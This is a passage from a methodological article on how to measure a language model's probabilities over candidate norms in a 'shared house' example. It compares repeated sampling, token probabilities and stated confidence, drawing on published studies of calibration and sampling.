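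Small samples are especially risky when researchers treat steady answers as beliefs. To study debates between AI systems, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put about 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, to each of four models. They ran each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. They also paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which some model's stance changed, which left 145. This is a sensible way to find out which answer a model leans toward, but five identical answers are weak evidence that it is certain, because a learner that gives N1 a probability of 0.75 would answer N1 all five times in almost a quarter of such runs.

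### Best guesses and proportional answers

More draws reduce sampling error, but we still can't tell from them whether the frequencies match the probabilities that the model assigns to the norms. Two learners could have the same posterior after two complaints but answer differently. One names each norm in proportion to its probability. The other always names the most probable norm, N1, so its measured entropy is zero whether we take ten draws or ten thousand.

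The difference persists as complaints come in. Over the first four complaints about labeled food, the proportional learner's entropy falls from 1.40 bits to 0.39, and the complaint about unlabeled eggs raises it to 1.12. The best guesser's entropy stays at zero because it always answers N1 before the egg complaint and N2 afterwards, so it appears certain of one rule and then of the other.

Neither learner is making a mistake. "Which norm holds?" is a request for an answer, and always giving the best guess is right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for answering in proportion to the probabilities (0.75² + 0.20² + 0.05²). Training that rewards correct answers should therefore push models toward best guesses. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) make the same argument about rewards that score one answer at a time in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

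Even if a model always gives its best guess, we can estimate its earlier odds from when its answer switches. The complaint about the eggs is 19 times as probable under N2 as under N1. If one such complaint changes the answer from N1 to N2, the odds on N1 over N2 were below 19 to 1 beforehand. If it takes two, the odds were between 19 to 1 and 361 to 1. This works only if the model gives a complaint the same weight as the reference learner does, which is one of the things the experiment tests.

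Real models are not pure best guessers on every kind of question. Nan and colleagues tested models on school mathematics, harder mathematics and factual questions, and found that agreement among repeated answers was a useful guide to whether a model was right, and a better one than its stated confidence. A pure best guesser would always agree with itself, so its agreement could not predict anything. But their result concerns correctness over many questions, and a model could show the same pattern even if the frequencies of its answers to any one question were far from its probabilities.

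### Sampling from a known distribution

One way to test the link is to tell a model the probabilities and ask it to draw from them. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three options with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and asked for one draw in each of 200 separate calls at temperature 1. The options' shares of the draws were 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of roughly 0.2 bits, compared with 1.49 bits for the stated distribution. When later models were given the same probabilities, the most frequent answer made up 100% of draws from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94.5% from GPT-5.4 and 66% from Gemini 3 Flash.

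GPT-4o had understood the instructions. When Jang and colleagues changed a 70/30 target to 30/70, the model's answer switched to the other option, as it would if the model always chose the more likely one. GPT-4o could also describe the distributions almost perfectly. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Averaged over five targets, the error was 0.52 for separate draws and 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single reply.

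Best guessing doesn't explain every failure. Arabi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a prompt stating that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. The model answered "heads" with probability 0.678. A model giving its best guess would have answered "tails", so something else must have favored "heads", perhaps a habit of giving that answer to questions about coins. For five of six types of distribution, the model correctly named the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but the probabilities it wrote out were as inaccurate as its draws. Larger models without special training did no better at sampling. Even choosing the best temperature for each target, with the right answer known, removed only 19% of the error.

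The 0.678 is the probability the model assigns to its next token, not a frequency from a few sampled answers, so sampling more would only confirm it.

Much of this seems to arise in post-training. In Jang and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 2, a model whose makers released every training stage, the average error was 0.24 before post-training and rose at each stage, reaching 0.44 at the end. Further training on text without instructions did not make another model, Qwen2.5, any worse. Training can also partly correct the problem. Arabi and colleagues rewarded an answer when it appeared less often among the other answers in its batch than the target required. The probability of heads fell to 0.041, much better but still eight times the target. The improvement partly carried over to prompts that left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them, for instance from the balls in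 an urn. Those prompts are closer to the shared house example, where nobody states the probabilities either.

Lists can make a model look like a better sampler than it is. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write long lists of numbers in given proportions, such as 70% twos and 10% each of ones, threes and fours. They compared the requested proportions, the token probabilities at each step and the finished list. In what they call D-models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, one number had a probability close to 1 at almost every step, but the most likely number kept changing, so the list as a whole had a reasonable mix. In E-models, including Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, the probabilities at each step were closer to the requested proportions. For both types, the proportions in the finished list closely matched the average token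 probabilities.

Repeated sampling can fail even for E-models. GPT-4o is an E-model here, but it gave one option 98% of the time in separate calls. Its good proportions seem to depend on having the list so far in context. When Jang and colleagues had it write ten separate lists of 20 draws, the numbers came in nearly the same order each time. A D-model in a new conversation also has no list to continue, so it would presumably keep giving its near-certain first choice.

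Models can also give the same answer repeatedly when a question has no single right answer. Parikh asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Every tree is a correct answer, so this agreement can't reflect confidence that oak is the right one. The same may happen with norms. "Don't eat other people's food" is a very familiar sentence, so a model could keep giving it in reply to an open question even if the complaints favored N1. Those answers would count toward N2.

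An experimenter can at least check for this in the shared house by telling the model, in a control prompt, that N1, N2 and N3 have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and asking it to pick one accordingly. If it picks N1 in 98% of the draws, then choosing N1 98% of the time after two complaints could reflect an implied posterior of 0.75 just as well as one of 0.98. If it picks N1 in about 75% of the draws, that is only weak reassurance, because following an instruction to randomize is a different task from saying which norm holds.

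### Repeated verdicts on moral dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied repeated sampling to everyday moral judgment. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. For each of 200 posts, they drew 15 answers from each model and divided the entropy of the answers by its maximum, so that 1 means an even spread over the five verdicts.

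The mean normalized entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek-V3. One dissenting answer among 15 gives a post an entropy of 0.15, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same answer all 15 times on more than 70% of the posts. Part of this consistency comes from the temperature of 0.4. That setting could by itself reduce a normalized entropy of 0.63, the value for the house posterior after two complaints, to about 0.15.

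Posts with higher entropy were also more likely to get a different verdict after the researchers altered the text, for example by retelling the story in the third person. To keep the two measurements separate, they computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and compared the verdict on the altered text with run 1. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3, but the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. As entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted chance of a different verdict rose from 15–25% to 35–55%.

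I think the reversals at high entropy are weak evidence that entropy detects real doubt, which a small push can tip either way. If two verdicts share the answers, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about two to one, and two draws from such a split differ 45% of the time even if nobody changes the text. The reversals at high entropy are therefore about as frequent as chance alone would produce. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would reverse only about 3% of verdicts, and the alterations clearly did matter there.

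Low entropy also did not mean that a verdict would hold under a different prompt. In a separate test on 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which applies to the whole conversation. This changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although repeated runs with the original layout disagreed only about 4% of the time. The 15 answers measure how much a model varies under one prompt. For the house, the experimenter should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several wordings and report the variation between them separately.

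We can't infer from the study how the models' beliefs were spread over norms. The prompts contained no labeled cases, so there was no posterior to compare the answers with. The answers were also verdicts, and different norms often lead to the same verdict. A model could blame the narrator 15 times out of 15 because it is sure which norm applies, or because every norm it considers condemns what the narrator did, just as all three house norms forbid taking the yogurt.

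## Reading uncertainty from token probabilities

An experimenter who can see the probabilities a model computes for its next token can read them from a single run instead of estimating them from repeated answers. One run can show a probability of 0.05 for N3, an answer that ten draws would miss more often than not. Providers report these probabilities as logarithms, which developers call logprobs.

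A language model assigns probabilities to text, so an experimenter who wants probabilities of norms has to choose which text to score. It can be a letter that stands for each norm, the norm's full wording, or the word "forbidden" after a description of a new act.

### A letter for each norm

The prompt describes how complaints arise, gives two complaints about labeled food, lists the three norms as options A, B and C, and ends with a request for one letter. Suppose the model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.60 to "A" (N1), 0.16 to "B" (N2) and 0.04 to "C" (N3), with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens, such as a "The" that would begin a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.80 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. These match the reference learner's posterior after two complaints.

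This division, called normalization, is fairly harmless when the letters have most of the probability. If their total were only 0.02, normalization could produce the same three numbers, but they would describe a reply that the model almost never gives. The experimenter should therefore also report the total before normalization. Some of the missing probability may belong to the letters, because many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. Both are the same answer, so their probabilities should be added. Some may also reflect doubt about the listed options, which a fourth option, "none of these", can capture.

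A preference for a letter or a position distorts these numbers too. Suppose a model gives option A twice the weight it should have. The result is 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 if A stands for N1, and 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10 if A stands for N3. The remedy is again to run all six orders and average the results. A plain average gives 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. Averaging the logarithms and then normalizing recovers 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 exactly, as long as the preference multiplies a letter's weight by the same factor every time.

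Measuring the preference in a prompt without complaints and dividing it out would also remove the model's prior. A model with a prior that most shared houses follow N2 would then look as if it had started with no preference between norms.

### The norm in full

Answer letters can only be used if the prompt lists the options. Without a list, the experimenter can end the prompt with "The rule in this house is:" and compute the probability that each norm's wording comes next by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

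This comparison is biased against longer wordings. "Don't take food that has someone else's name on it" has about five more tokens than "Don't take other people's food". If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, the longer sentence becomes 32 times less probable. A complaint about labeled food favors N1 over N2 by a factor of only 1.9, so it would take more than five complaints to offset the difference in length.

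The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is their product raised to the power 1/n for n tokens. This works well enough for ranking answers, but it badly distorts a posterior. Suppose all three wordings have ten tokens and their probabilities are in the correct ratio of 0.75 to 0.20 to 0.05. Taking the tenth root of each and normalizing gives 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. This nearly erases the evidence from the two complaints, because taking the tenth root has the same effect as setting the temperature to 10.

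A better correction is to divide each wording's probability with the complaints in the prompt by its probability without them. Length and familiarity affect both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel. For the reference learner, two complaints multiply the probability of N1 by 2.24, N2 by 0.59 and N3 by 0.16. These ratios measure the update but not the prior, which has to come from another measurement, such as the probabilities of option letters in a prompt without complaints. The ratios can also mislead if the complaints affect word choice. For example, a prompt full of labels makes the word "label" more probable, whichever norm the model favors.

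Each norm also has many wordings, so evaluators should add the probabilities of those wordings rather than average them. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives a medical example. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17, while a second prompt with the same evidence gives them 0.20 and 0.35. Either phrase alone suggests that the model's assessment changed between prompts, but the two probabilities add up to 0.55 both times.

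An experimenter can't list every wording of an answer, and the listed wordings may not include the one the model would use. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared models' own answers to factual questions with the dataset's reference answers, scoring each by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. When the model was right, its own wording scored 0.833 on average and the reference wording 0.460, even though the two were sometimes identical.

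Dixon treats probability on unlisted text as missing information, not as zero. Suppose the listed wordings have a total probability of 0.30 for N1, 0.08 for N2 and 0.02 for N3. Normalizing gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 again, but 0.60 of the probability is on other text. If all of that text expresses one of the three norms, the probability of N1 could be anything from 0.30 to 0.90. With letters that have a total probability of 0.98, the range would be only 0.02 wide.

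### Verdicts on new acts

The experimenter can ask about acts, which avoids having to word the norms. After the two complaints in the prompt, the experimenter describes Ana's unlabeled milk and asks whether taking it is forbidden or allowed. The verdict probability is the probability of "forbidden" divided by the combined probability of both words. A second prompt has the same question about her shampoo.

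The reference learner gives a probability of 0.25 for the milk and 0.05 for the shampoo. As with repeated verdicts, N3 gets the shampoo's 0.05, N2 gets the difference between the milk and the shampoo, 0.20, and N1 gets the remaining 0.75.

Each test act supplies one linear equation, because its verdict probability is the average of P(forbidden | act, norm) over the posterior. The probabilities of the norms must also sum to one, which gives another equation. The experimenter knows what each norm implies for each act and measures the verdict probabilities, so they can solve these equations for the posterior. To guarantee at most one solution, the matrix of P(forbidden | act, norm), with a row for each act, a column for each norm, and an added row of ones, must have rank equal to the number of norms. K norms therefore require at least K − 1 acts.

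Verdict probabilities may not show how the model's belief is divided among the norms, even if every pair of norms disagrees about some act. With a fourth candidate, N4, which protects labeled food and toiletries, any two of the four norms still disagree about the milk or the shampoo. But if both verdict probabilities are 0.5, the model could be split evenly between N1 and N3 or between N2 and N4. A question about Ana's batteries, which only N3 protects, would distinguish the two cases because the probability of a "forbidden" verdict would be 0.5 in the first and zero in the second.

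Extra acts are useful even when the system already has one solution. All three original norms treat Ana's milk and Ben's unlabeled eggs alike, so the two verdict probabilities should be equal. If they aren't, something other than the norm is affecting the answers. The experimenter can then find the posterior that best fits all the measurements and report the remaining error.

The choice of verdict words can bias the measurement. Some models may give "forbidden" too much probability because it is the cautious reply, and if one word takes two tokens and the other takes one, scoring only the first token can include the probability of unrelated words. Two control acts help correct these biases. Every candidate norm forbids the labeled yogurt and none forbids the newcomer's own milk, so their probabilities of being forbidden should be 1 and 0. Suppose a model instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, and compresses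 everything in between proportionally. Then Ana's milk comes out at 0.30 and her shampoo at 0.14. Without correction, these values give N3 a probability of 0.14, almost three times too high. Subtracting 0.1 from each value and dividing by 0.8 restores 0.25 and 0.05. If the controls were only 0.1 apart, the same correction would multiply every measurement error by ten.

### When sampling gives the same numbers

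If the answer is a single token, the temperature is 1, and the program samples from the whole distribution, repeated sampling estimates the same probabilities that the experimenter could have read directly. The two methods then differ only by sampling error.

Many services sample only from the most probable tokens, using a setting called top-p. Tokens are added from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p, and the rest are excluded. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, recent Claude models accept only 0.99 for this setting. After four complaints, the reference learner gives N1 and N2 a combined probability of 0.995. A model with the same probabilities, answering in one token with top-p at 0.99, would therefore never answer N3, however often the experimenter asked.

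Written reasoning causes a larger difference. The final token's probability depends on the reasoning, so the probability of an answer is an average:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over lines of reasoning r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

A model might reason to N1 in 75% of runs, N2 in 20% and N3 in 5%, each time giving its conclusion a probability of 0.99. Any single run then has an entropy below 0.1 bits, but the probabilities averaged over runs are close to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, which have an entropy of about one bit. Measuring this uncertainty requires averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy. Averaging the entropies of the runs would again give a misleading figure below 0.1 bits.

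When every final probability is near zero or one, the experimenter learns little more from averaging a hundred of them than from counting a hundred answers, so token probabilities lose most of their advantage over repeated sampling. Asking for an immediate answer avoids the averaging, but it measures the model's posterior without reasoning, which may differ from its posterior after reasoning.

### Sharper answers without more evidence

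Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of one-token answers and then normalizes them. This turns 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 into 0.93, 0.06 and 0.005, which is exactly the reference learner's posterior after four complaints, although the model has seen only two. The match is exact because the three norms started out equally probable, so squaring has the same effect as two more complaints with the same likelihoods as the first two. If the prior had favored N2, squaring would have doubled the effect of the prior as well as that of the evidence.

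An experimenter can set the temperature back to 1, but cannot undo post-training that has sharpened the model's probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2 got worse at sampling with each stage of post-training, which suggests that such training can change probabilities substantially. Developers rarely publish the information needed to judge this effect in a particular model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

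Sharpening affects verdicts differently because it acts on each one separately. The table shows the posterior an experimenter would infer from a model whose outputs match the reference learner's, except that squaring has sharpened them.

| Complaints | What is sharpened | N1 | N2 | N3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| None | option letters | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
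| None | verdicts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 2 labeled food | nothing | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 labeled food | option letters | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 2 labeled food | verdicts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.50 |

In the third row, before any complaint, the milk is forbidden with probability 2/3 and the shampoo with probability 1/3. Squaring changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities that a learner with a strong prior for N2 would give. The model has no such prior, but squaring favors N2 because N2 agrees with the more probable verdict on both acts. An experimenter who has only verdict probabilities could easily mistake this effect for knowledge about shared houses.

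From a single posterior, no one can tell whether a model sharpens its outputs or overreacts to evidence. That takes a series of cases.

### The same answer after a different prompt

An answer's token probabilities also depend on preceding text that carries no evidence. Kim and Kang measured the size of this effect while keeping the answer fixed. They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters (two from Mistral AI, two from Alibaba's Qwen series, and Meta's Llama 3) on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations of model and dataset.

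Each model first received a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the grading, and changed only the context in which they computed the guess's token score, the geometric mean described above. What they call the bare context contained the question followed by "Answer:". The original context contained the full prompt that had produced the guess, with "Guess:" at the start of the model's reply.

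The mean token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. In the bare context, the models looked underconfident because their scores were below their accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations. In the original context, they looked overconfident because their scores were above their accuracy in all 20.

Kim and Kang then compared token scores with stated confidence on two measures. The first is calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. On this measure, the gap between the two kinds of confidence averaged 0.304 in the bare context, and changing the context moved it by 0.287. The second is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. On this measure, the gap was 0.145 and moved by 0.189. Counting only clear cases, the better kind of confidence changed in eight combinations on each measure.

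In the second result, the token score's chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 0.568 in the bare context to 0.757 in the original one, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Stated confidence therefore looked better than the token score on average in the bare context and worse in the original one, although the answers were identical. A change of scale could not explain this, because raising every score in proportion would leave the ranking unchanged.

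Kim and Kang changed the prompt step by step and traced most of the difference to the instruction. Telling the model to give only a short guess had a large effect on the token scores, while moving the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply had little. Asking for a probability raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking. Part of the rise comes from selection. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so a guess tends to score well in the context that produced it. When a model had given two guesses to a question under two prompts, their scores were almost equal in the bare context, but in the original context the guess produced there scored 0.187 higher.

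The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. In models without post-training, the effect on calibration error was about half as large, and the ranking improved in only nine of 20 combinations.

These questions have right answers. When three norms fit the complaints, nobody can grade N1 as correct, so the calibration errors have no direct counterpart in the shared house. The jump in token scores doesn't depend on grading and could well occur with norms, but it is less clear how much would remain after normalization, because a prompt that raises the scores of all three wordings by the same factor leaves their normalized probabilities unchanged. Having the model answer with a letter may be safer. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter in both contexts, the calibration gap changed by 0.057 or less in four of the models.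 In the remaining model, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

For the shared house, it makes sense to compute token probabilities in the prompt where the model would actually answer, and to publish that prompt in full. That prompt is still only one of many with the same meaning. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording of a question with one answer to each of six paraphrases. The spread of answers across paraphrases better predicted whether a model was right, and paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy.

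They also split total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each wording and the uncertainty due to differences between wordings. Suppose half the wordings of the house prompt give N1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. The average probability is 0.75, so the entropy of "N1 or not" is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.72 bits is the average entropy within a wording, and 0.09 bits comes from differences between wordings. Those 0.09 bits come from the prompts, not the complaints, and the reference learner has no equivalent.

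### Confidence in a supplied answer

In another test, Kim and Kang put their own answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. An experimenter might ask about N1, N2 and N3 in turn the same way.

Wording affected confidence here too. For questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than another correct form. The standard form was also much closer to the models' own answers. The correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. It got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Answers of the wrong kind got an average confidence of 0.183, so the ratings did depend on the answer being rated.

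On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one, although the prompt did not identify which model had produced each answer. If three plausible norms get similarly high ratings, this may be because the ratings separate plausible answers poorly, rather than because the posterior is even.

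### Mapping the probabilities to a posterior

Letters, wordings and verdicts all distort the posterior, so one might try to learn the distortion and reverse it. Dixon treats this as an inverse problem. In the medical example, an independent probability model assigns three patient states probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the language model's phrases, grouped by meaning, give 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. With many such pairs, a statistician can fit a map from the language model's numbers to the reference posterior and test it on new cases. Dixon did this with two language models and 520 financial scenarios with known posteriors, and the map recovered posteriors on scenarios it had not been fitted to.

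The method works only if different posteriors produce different outputs. If a heavily sharpened model gives "A" a probability of 1.00 whether the posterior probability of N1 should be 0.75 or 0.93, no map from output to posterior can recover the difference. If the output changes only slightly with the posterior, a tiny error in the output becomes a large error in the estimated posterior.

For the shared house, the experimenter could generate many sets of complaints, compute the reference learner's posterior for each and fit the map to those posteriors. This would help predict the learner's posterior from the model's output, but it would spoil the test of whether the model updates like the learner. If the model responded to every complaint half as strongly as it should, the map would correct for this and the model would appear perfectly Bayesian. Dixon makes no claim about a model's internal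 beliefs. It would be safer to fit the map on control prompts that directly state the probabilities of N1, N2 and N3, then apply it to prompts with complaints. Any underreaction to the complaints would then remain visible, provided the model distorts stated and inferred probabilities in the same way.

### Which models still show their probabilities

The strongest commercial models mostly don't provide token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers not to request them or set the temperature, because the models support neither. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that older model allows both, but only with reasoning turned off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI hides the reasoning text, so an experimenter can't hold one line of reasoning fixed and examine the answer that follows.

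Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API accepts but ignores requests for token probabilities, and always leaves their field in the reply empty. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a respondent told J_Kvt that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns token probabilities, by design. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

Even a service that offers token probabilities may return only some of them. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they had written but often failed when asked for two or more alternatives. An experimenter can instead repeat the question until each letter has appeared once, recording its probability when it does. With N3 at 0.05, this takes about 20 draws on average, far fewer than counting answers would need for the same precision.

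Models with downloadable weights have none of these restrictions, because experimenters run the network themselves and can compute the probability of any text after any prompt. Experimenters can therefore compare all three readings on the same model mainly when they use open models. With most leading commercial models, they have to rely on repeated sampling and stated confidence.

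## Asking the model to state its confidence

An experimenter can also ask the model how probable each norm is. This works with any chat model, and one reply can contain a whole posterior. But the model writes these numbers as text, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent with each other or with the verdicts it gives.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model which norm it favors and how confident it is in that norm. After two complaints about labeled food, a model that matches the reference learner would answer "N1, 75%". This answer doesn't show how the other 25% is divided between N2 and N3, so the entropy could be anything from 0.81 to 1.06 bits. The number is also hard to compare over time because the favored norm can change. After four such complaints the answer would be "N1, 93%", and after the complaint about the eggs it would be "N2, 56%". The probability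 of N2 has risen from 6% to 56%, but the drop in the reported number from 93% to 56% could be mistaken for a moderate loss of confidence.

Asking for a full distribution avoids both problems. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts the model for fewer than five possible answers, always including "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1. For the house, the options would be N1, N2, N3 and "none of these". If "none of these" starts at 10%, the reference learner gives it 2% after two complaints. A model that gives it 30% may be giving weight to norms that the experimenter didn't list. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that this format improved calibration on several sets of questions with a limited range of answers, but worsened it for a small model on olympiad mathematics.

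The experimenter can instead ask about each norm in a separate conversation, so the model can give probabilities that don't sum to 1. Every prompt should state that only one norm holds in the house. Otherwise, because all three norms fit complaints about labeled food, a model could take the question to be "does N2 fit?" and reasonably answer 100% three times. High confidence in several answers is appropriate for the questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), but not for a question with only one correct norm. A 2023 prompt, which *PIE* (2025) reproduces, tells the model that the probabilities of its guesses are independent. That instruction would be wrong here, because a higher probability for N1 must lower the others.

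The fourth option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, each assigned a range, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). After four complaints about labeled food, both N2 and N3 would be "No chance", although N2 is 13 times as probable as N3. If the prompt gives no ranges, the experimenter also has to work out what probability the model means by "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such words much as people do but assign them higher probabilities, so a conversion table based on human usage would give numbers that are too low.

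### Do the numbers fit together?

If exactly one of the three norms holds, the probabilities the model states separately for each should sum to 1. The probabilities it states for "the rule is N1" and "the rule is not N1" should also sum to 1.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such checks on 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning turned off, for the probability that each label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. In 47 of 480 pairs, the model assigned a probability above 0.5 to both a statement and its negation.

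Averages can hide such errors. The model's stated probabilities for the three labels summed to about 1.03 on average, close to the correct total of 1, but Li and colleagues' figures imply a sum of about 0.91 for pairs of sentences and 1.22 for medical research questions. An experimenter should therefore check the sum for each set of complaints separately.

Dividing the three numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1, but it may not make them more accurate. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for the three labels, given separately, summed to 1.14 on average. Rescaling them brought them no closer to the probabilities Jev gave when it chose among all three labels at once.

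Another check compares the stated distribution with stated verdict probabilities. In an invented example, a model sees some complaints and states 70% for N1, 20% for N2 and 10% for N3. N2 and N3 both protect Ana's unlabeled milk, so this implies a 30% chance that the milk is protected. The experimenter then asks for that chance directly in a new conversation with the same complaints, and the model answers 60%.

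No posterior over the three norms can produce both answers, so the estimate depends on which one is used. If the model also gives the shampoo 10%, the direct answers imply 40% for N1, 50% for N2 and 10% for N3. N2 is then the most probable norm, and the entropy is 1.36 bits instead of 1.16.

The model's direct answer may reflect general good manners or a norm that isn't on the list. Adding "none of these" to the list helps test the second explanation. Unlisted norms may or may not protect the milk, so the direct answer can exceed the combined probability of N2 and N3 by up to the probability of "none of these". If N2 and N3 stay at 20% and 10%, the model would have to give "none of these" at least 30% for its direct answer of 60% to be coherent. Otherwise at least one of the answers is wrong, but this check doesn't show which.

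Coherent answers can also be uninformative. A model that ignores the complaints and always assigns a probability of 1/3 to each norm, 2/3 to the milk and 1/3 to the shampoo passes every check.

### Rounding, scales and repetition

Models asked to state their confidence mostly repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Even when sampled at temperature 1, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 88% of the time. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) likewise found only a handful of distinct values in models' forecasts about scientific hypotheses.

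In the shared house, rounding can hide an update. After four complaints about labeled food, the reference learner's probabilities are 93.0%, 6.5% and 0.5%. After a fifth, they are 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1%. A model with the same probabilities that rounds to the nearest 5% would state 95%, 5% and 0% both times. The learner's entropy falls from 0.39 to 0.23 bits, but the entropy of the model's stated probabilities stays at 0.29 bits, so the model would seem to have ignored the fifth complaint.

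Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 meaning as well as its accuracy would allow. With the shorter scale, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. But each step on that scale is worth five percentage points, so it would also hide the effect of the fifth complaint. Asking for odds might work better, because the fifth complaint doubles the odds on N1 over N2 from 14 to 1 to 28 to 1, although models may round odds too. Unusual scales are risky, since up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly out of range when the scale ran from 3 to 38.

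Repeating the question can recover some of the lost detail. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) describes sampling several answers with their confidences and combining them. If a model writes 95% in six conversations and 90% in four, the average is 93%. As with written reasoning, the experimenter should average the distributions before computing the entropy. If the model writes 95% every time, more repetition won't help. With an open model, an experimenter can also look at the logits behind the number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the logits just before the model writes its confidence and subtracts the average for a set of low numbers from the average for a set of high ones. This difference can change even when the written number stays the same.

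The rest of the prompt should stay the same. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) added principles of truthfulness to the prompt and announced payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". The calibration error of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence fell from 0.172 to 0.104. An experimenter who changed such instructions between complaints could mistake the effect of the change for learning.

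### Before or after an answer

A model that names N1 and then states a confidence is rating an answer it has already given. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how this happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on factual questions. They found that the network forms a confidence signal as it processes the answer, stores it at the line break that follows, and retrieves it when it writes the number. When they copied the network's activity at that line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

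Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

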